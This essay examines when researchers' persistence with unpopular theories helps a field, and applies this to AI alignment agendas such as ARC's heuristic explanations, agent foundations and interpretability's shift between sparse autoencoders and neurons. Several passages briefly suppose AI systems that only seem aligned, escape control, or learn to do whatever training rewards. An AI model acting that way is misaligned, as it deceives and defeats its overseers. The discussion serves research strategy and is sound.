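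| Papers in the dead star's subfield | Change relative to the matched subfields |
|---|---|
| By the star's former collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, among the most-cited 1% of papers | +38% |
| By everyone else, among the least-cited quarter of papers | −3%, not clearly different from zero |

The star's collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so total output rose by about 5%, though this figure is uncertain. The newcomers were mostly established scientists from other fields rather than the star's old rivals. They worked on the subfield's central questions but used ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that cited some of its earlier work did not rise.

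Fields do change when their leading scientists die, but not quite as Planck described. The newcomers generally did not overturn what the star had believed. The effect also came mostly from stars who died relatively young, and was small and uncertain for older ones, which does not fit well with the idea that change in a field depends on its oldest members dying.

The study didn't measure whether the stars were stubborn. Few had been in a position to keep people out. In their last five years, only three of the 452 had sat on a grant panel of the US National Institutes of Health, and another three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to compete with someone so eminent. Papers by non-collaborators increased by about 13% in the subfields of the more highly cited stars and 4% in those of the others.

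The stars' collaborators may have done more to keep people out. Among the more highly cited stars, the increase was about 14% where few or none of their collaborators had served on grant panels, and there was no increase where more had. This is only a correlation, and the group with no increase was small, but one would expect this pattern if reviewers favoured the star's approach.

It is also unclear whether science as a whole gained. The newcomers published no more than before, so their work in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues concluded in an earlier working paper that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". In the published version, they leave that question open and add that control by a few leaders may help a young field develop shared methods.

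### Persistence and gatekeeping

These studies mix three kinds of behaviour that have very different effects on a community:

| What a scientist does | Nearest equivalent in the models | What happens to the rival theory |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to believe a new theory | A strong prior or confirmation bias | Others can still test it |
| Stays with her own line of work | Inertia, or a holdout | Others can still test it |
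| Keeps others out through reviewing, funding or hiring | None in the basic bandit model | Fewer people can test it |

In the bandit model, scientists who refuse to believe a rival theory or who stay with their own work can help by keeping a neglected theory under test. But gatekeepers decide what other people can work on. If most gatekeepers favour the leading theory, they remove the variety that stubbornness is supposed to protect.

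This can happen even if supporters of both theories are equally biased. Suppose 70% of a field works on theory A and 30% on theory B, and everyone applies for a grant. Three randomly chosen members of the field vote on each application, and each supports only applications for her own theory. An application for A wins a majority 78% of the time, and one for B 22%. Since B also has fewer applicants, it gets about 11% of the grants. If only the winners stay in the field to apply and review in the next round, B gets about 0.4%. If everyone had been just as attached to their own theory but had reviewed applications fairly, the field would still be split 70 to 30.

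Some gatekeeping can protect a minority view. In 2013 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference devoted to deep learning, where reviewers understood the method and took it seriously. Within a few years it was one of the field's three leading conferences. Gatekeeping threatens the variety of theories when one group controls all the funding and places to publish, but not when each group has a venue of its own.

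Novel work may meet more resistance from funders than from journals. Bao and colleagues cite several studies in which grant panels marked down novel proposals, whereas research on journals has found that reviewers and editors favour novel manuscripts. Panels may have good reasons to be cautious, since few reviewers can judge a method that hardly anyone uses, but the community still loses whatever results the rejected projects would have produced.

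### How much stubbornness there already is

Real scientists have training, equipment and reputations to protect, and many of them change direction more slowly than the researchers in Zollman's original simulations. Lasting refusal to believe a successful theory seems much less common, at least in the few cases studied. There is too little evidence to say how common gatekeeping is.

Persistence may also be increasing because the scientific workforce is getting older and scientists stay on familiar topics more as they age. Clancy's *Age and the Impact of Innovations* reports that the share of American scientists and engineers with doctorates who were aged 40 to 55 fell from about half in 1993 to just under 40% in 2019. Growth in the share over 55 accounted for most of the difference. Diverse Education describes a study of biomedical papers in which early-career authors were more likely to try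 newer ideas.

These studies don't show whether scientists are already stubborn enough to prevent lock-in, because one can't convert a citation's age or the similarity of two papers into the weight of a prior or a number of rounds of inertia. But they suggest that encouraging everyone to be more stubborn would be a poor way to help a neglected theory. If 90 people in a field work on the leading theory and 10 on its rival, most of the people who became more stubborn would be working on the leading theory, and the 90 would still do most of the reviewing.

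## Committed agendas in AI alignment research

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend, even once the systems are more capable than the people supervising them. Many researchers in the field fear that a powerful system which only seemed to share its developers' aims could escape their control.

Several agendas in alignment research depend on a few people who have pursued them for years. Nobody knows yet which of these people are right, so hindsight can't bias how we judge them the way it does for ulcers or continental drift. We can still check whether the field meets the conditions under which the models show stubborn researchers to be helpful.

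### Different views of the problem

Researchers in the bandit model disagree about which theory works better, but they agree on what counts as a success. Alignment researchers often disagree about what they need to solve:

| Agenda | What its supporters think is missing |
|---|---|
| Agent foundations | A precise account of what it means for a system to reason and have goals |
| Natural abstractions | A way to tell whether an AI's concepts match human ones |
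| Learning-theoretic agenda | Mathematical guarantees about how a learning system will behave |
| Heuristic explanations | A way to predict rare behaviour without waiting for it to occur |
| Interpretability | An understanding of what happens inside existing AI systems |

People who think the field lacks a theory of goals may regard better tools for inspecting today's systems as progress on the wrong problem. Others doubt that theory will help at all. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments and "dumb hacks", and he expected alignment to progress the same way.

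### Who stayed and who left

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. Between 2017 and 2020 it turned mainly to research that involved more engineering. MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that its top priority was now public communication and policy. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop the most advanced AI development.

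MIRI also closed its agent foundations team. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not yet found funding to continue. In December, MIRI (2024) judged that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", though it still supported some. So the best-known organization with a committed agenda was not a permanent holdout. It gave lack of time as its reason for leaving, rather than having found the agenda mistaken.

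John Wentworth, an independent researcher, works on natural abstractions. His hypothesis is that very different minds will learn many of the same high-level concepts, such as "tree", because these concepts summarise the world efficiently. If so, people might be able to find human concepts inside an AI system and use them to specify its goals. In December 2024 he published a postmortem of the field, *The Field of AI Alignment*, which opens with the story of a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth had hoped the field would soon settle on a paradigm, in something like Kuhn's sense, but he now called that hope "basically dead". He continued with his own approach, and in 2025 he and David Lorell published a paper on the conditions under which two agents that make the same predictions can translate between their concepts.

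Vanessa Kosoy set out her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018. *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* presents the agenda's goals and the case that making AI reliably safe at scale requires more theory. She and Alexander Appel have developed a theory of how an agent can learn when none of its hypotheses about the world is exactly right.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. Suppose a network does something disastrous on one input in ten billion. A million random tests would have about a 0.01% chance of revealing the problem. ARC wants to estimate such risks by analysing the network's internal structure, and then to train the network until the estimated risk is acceptably small.

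ARC has made progress on a simpler problem. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's researchers moved on from their earlier tests to simple, untrained networks with random weights. They conjecture that, for any type of network, this kind of analysis can estimate average behaviour at least as well as running the network on random inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by an ARC staff member, reports a method that does better than random testing for one simple type of network. Another ARC researcher wrote that progress in 2025 was the fastest since at least 2022.

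But trained networks are not random, and ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use the structure that training adds. The ARC researcher says continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also mostly paused its work on detecting when a network gets a good result for the wrong reasons, which is another of its aims.

ARC's agenda has a hard core much like the ones Lakatos described, the assumption that every surprising behaviour of a network has an explanation. When one of their estimates fails, ARC's researchers infer that a more sophisticated argument would account for the failure, so no single failure can refute the assumption. They also claim that a computer can find these explanations without much more effort than it took to train the network. This claim is riskier and could fail within a few years.

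Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, after working on AI safety for the US government. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the riskier claim less than even odds, and ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He is pursuing the agenda without believing that it will probably succeed, but he calls it the best single backup plan if other methods fail. If ARC does fail, he thinks there is a good chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

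Interpretability researchers have changed direction more often. For several years many of them relied on sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to re-describe another network's internal activity as a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Google DeepMind's team tested whether these features helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those used in training. In a 2025 progress update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that the features did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. The team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders "for the moment".

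By the end of the year the team had changed its goals as well as its method. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they can measure progress directly. They still allow curiosity-driven research, but recommend setting a time limit and then running a practical test of whether the results are useful.

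Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move a year later. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). One reason is that recent models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so developers may need to look inside the models to notice misbehaviour.

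Sparse autoencoders still have supporters. Researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme were developing a new version in June 2026, according to the company's *Circuits Updates* (2026). In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that the method may be worse for acting on known concepts, but argue that it is especially good at discovering unknown ones.

### The return to neurons

A neural network is made of connected units called neurons, and the simplest way to study the network is to find out what each neuron responds to. Interpretability research began this way, but most researchers gave up the approach because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

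In 2023 researchers at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* reports that people in a blind test rated the features as much easier to interpret than the neurons. Studying features instead of neurons then became a large part of the field.

Nick Cammarata helped make the case against treating neurons as the units for understanding neural networks. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a network that appeared to spread its car detector across several unrelated dog neurons. A project he started at OpenAI later rated only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that he and others had misread the evidence. No later part of the network recovers the car from those dog neurons,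 and he knows of no other published example. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and estimates that in a modern language model about 90% of these have one main function and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

Research on neurons never stopped, but loyalists did not simply keep the idea alive until the others came back. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, cites work on neurons from 2021, 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026. An important result came out months before the essay, when Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can trace a model's computations through about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features.

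Most of these people don't seem to have been holdouts in the models' sense. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists a 2023 paper by Gurnee and colleagues among those that turned the field against neurons, but a 2024 paper by Gurnee and colleagues is on Tigges and colleagues' list of work that continued with neurons. Cammarata accepted the case against neurons and later returned to studying them. Shone and Dunlap did their research at Anthropic, which had helped to lead the move to features.

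Cammarata attributes his change of mind to many months of studying neurons and circuits with better tools and newer models. His essay doesn't show whether he would have returned to the approach without the people who had kept working on it. They probably made it easier for others to follow him by supplying methods and independent results. But the approach was also unusually easy to revive, because anyone can examine the neurons in an open model.

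Radomski and colleagues doubted that anyone would find a real community that had abandoned the better theory mainly because misleading results had spread widely. If Cammarata is right, the interpretability community comes close. Almost everybody in the field knew the early examples, but few people checked them. Work on features kept producing data about neurons for comparison, but it did not correct the mistake because the tools made the neurons look worse than they were.

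However, it isn't settled that neurons are the better choice. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

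The strongest challenge is about how many neurons matter at once. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of one model's specialised neurons for each piece of text, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The group inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error when it tested 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The largest model in one family needed about 286,000 neurons for each word or part of a word, compared with 14,000 for the smallest. Both sides could be right, because each neuron might have one clear job while a single prediction still involves more neurons than a person could follow.

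Sparse autoencoders have meanwhile lost some of their advantage. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that they recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known. If more researchers return to neurons, those still working on sparse autoencoders may become the next holdouts.

### How well the bandit model fits

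In the bandit model, a researcher learns how good a theory is by working on it. This is partly true in alignment. DeepMind's team compared sparse autoencoders with a simpler method on the same task and found that the autoencoders did worse, and ARC can check whether its estimates beat random testing. But these tests cover only intermediate steps. The final test is whether a method works on AI systems more capable than people, and researchers can't repeat that test enough times to measure how often the method fails.

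Researchers also disagree about which intermediate steps matter. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that developers could take existing methods much further. A reader replied that most of these methods are just ordinary training with rewards, and doubted that taking them further would normally be enough. When researchers can't agree on which methods exist, more results may not lead them to a shared view the way they do in the model.

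The researchers described here publish most of their work online, often with comments from critics. DeepMind's team released its negative results although it did not think they suited a formal paper, and an ARC researcher wrote *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* about the difficulties of ARC's own approach. But publishing a proof doesn't help much if very few people can tell whether it matters. ARC can hand some of its problems to academics in other fields, but the ARC researcher writes that another part still requires too much background to hand over.

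Some holdouts have kept producing results, as the model requires. Wentworth, Kosoy and ARC's researchers have all published new mathematics since they adopted their agendas. Demski's experience shows how easily this can stop, because even a willing researcher needs a salary. Organisations that don't change strategy also face pressure. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one reader pointed out that other groups had changed course when they realised a strategy was failing, and asked for concrete reasons to donate to MIRI instead.

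Alignment is a hard problem in the sense that mattered in the simulations, where stubbornness helped small groups with little data. Each theoretical agenda has only a few researchers and produces a few important results a year. One year's results, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence of whether an agenda can succeed.

It is less clear whether the field would converge without its holdouts. Christiano puts the large majority of alignment research into three groups: influencing what AI systems learn from training, preventing harmful behaviour, and detecting misalignment. Within interpretability, the teams at DeepMind and Anthropic both moved towards work with quicker practical uses. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Growth this fast can spread a fashionable method quickly.

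Disagreements about what the problem is keep researchers apart even when nobody is stubborn. An online review of technical AI safety research lists ARC's approach, *Heuristic explanations*, as a separate agenda and counts five papers on it. It counts four on proofs that a safety method would work given enough resources. So the theoretical agendas survive, but on a small scale.

Funders also spread their grants to some extent. In February 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest private funder, invited applications for about $40 million across 21 research areas. Most of the areas involved experiments on existing AI systems, but others included estimating rare misbehaviour from a network's internals, which is close to ARC's problem, and new "moonshots". The list suggests that a neglected agenda need not depend entirely on its supporters' determination, though it doesn't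 show how the money was eventually divided.

### Short timelines

Communities in the simulations had thousands of rounds to correct a mistake. In an earlier example, six researchers with strong priors needed about 493 rounds to adopt the better theory. If each round stood for a month's work, they would need about 41 years. Many alignment researchers expect to have far less time before AI systems surpass people at most work.

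A deadline can change which agenda deserves effort, even if nobody learns anything new about either. Suppose a slow agenda needs eight years before developers can use it and then has a 30% chance of solving the problem, while a quick one needs one year and has a 5% chance. If there is a 50% chance that eight years remain, the slow agenda has a 15% chance overall and is the better choice. If there is only a 10% chance that eight years remain, its overall chance falls to 3%, and the quick agenda is better as long as there is more than a 60% chance that one year remains. MIRI's decision and the two interpretability teams' interest in nearer results are consistent with this reasoning.

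Short timelines can also be a reason to stay with an agenda. Someone with three years left who needs two years to retrain will get only one useful year out of switching. And if the leading methods fail late, nobody will have time to start an alternative from nothing, so it has to be well developed by then. Christiano argues that even a successful effort to delay dangerous AI would probably gain months or years, not decades, and that people would spend much of that time dealing with emergencies.

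In the bandit model, a holdout helps her colleagues by producing results that gradually persuade them. In alignment research, they could benefit from her work even if they go on disagreeing with her, provided that it is ready to use if their own fails.

AI may also speed up the slow agendas. ARC already uses language models heavily in its research and is hiring someone to automate more of it. Christiano expects that AI may remain poor at broader conceptual and strategic work for some time, which would make it harder for people to start ambitious new projects. If so, AI will most help agendas whose supporters have already turned vague questions into precise problems. That would favor ARC over a theory that its founder has mostly not written down. This is an inference, since nobody has compared how much AI has accelerated different agendas.

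### Insurance and what it costs

The best argument for keeping researchers who stay committed to unpopular agendas is that the popular methods may all fail for the same reason. Christiano estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods break down before AI broadly surpasses people. For instance, sufficiently capable systems might learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the training, and several ways of improving training would then fail together.

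Suppose ten popular methods would all work in the same 70% of cases and fail in the other 30%. Adding an eleventh method that works in those same cases leaves the field's chance of success at 70%, while adding an unusual method with only a 10% chance of working raises it to 73%, if its success is independent of theirs. The unusual method can therefore be the better one to add, even though anyone comparing the two by their own chances of success would choose the popular one.

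ARC's work will most likely not prevent a catastrophe. Christiano thinks its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, which is a 1 in 250 chance of preventing one. He considers that an exceptional opportunity given what is at stake. But these are his own estimates of his organisation's value, and a small error in any of them could change how it compares with other projects.

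Some people doubt that researchers can use estimates like these to identify valuable long-term work. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody could have predicted how the most important breakthroughs would change the world, and imagined Newton considering only plans that he thought would work within ten years. But supporters of a hopeless agenda could say the same. The argument is a reason to fund some research without a clear use, but it doesn't help anyone choose which research to fund.

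Critics can answer that alignment has few experienced researchers and little time, so the field loses a lot when a capable person spends five years on a failed idea. A loyal organisation can also harm its own agenda when it gives up. One commenter on Wentworth's postmortem thought that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that every approach like agent foundations was doomed. If so, they treated MIRI's pessimism about the time available as evidence about the ideas. One group's change of mind would have done less damage if several independent groups had been pursuing the agenda.

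Still, the theoretical loyalists probably take up only a small share of the field's effort. If 25 people in a field of 500 work on agendas that fail, the field loses 5% of its work. It could lose far more if 200 people adopt the same popular method and that method contributes little. Sparse autoencoders may prove to be an example, although they have produced some useful results. DeepMind's team limited its losses by testing them against a simple alternative and changing course when the autoencoders did worse.

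The same kind of test could limit the harm done by loyalty to a failing agenda. ARC's researchers have named a failure that would worry them, and Christiano has estimated when they might recognise it. Funders could ask other committed groups to do the same. They could also continue to support people whose results are useful to rivals, even if the agenda itself fails. The groups would need to choose the tests before seeing the results, because otherwise a determined supporter could always find a reason to continue for another year.
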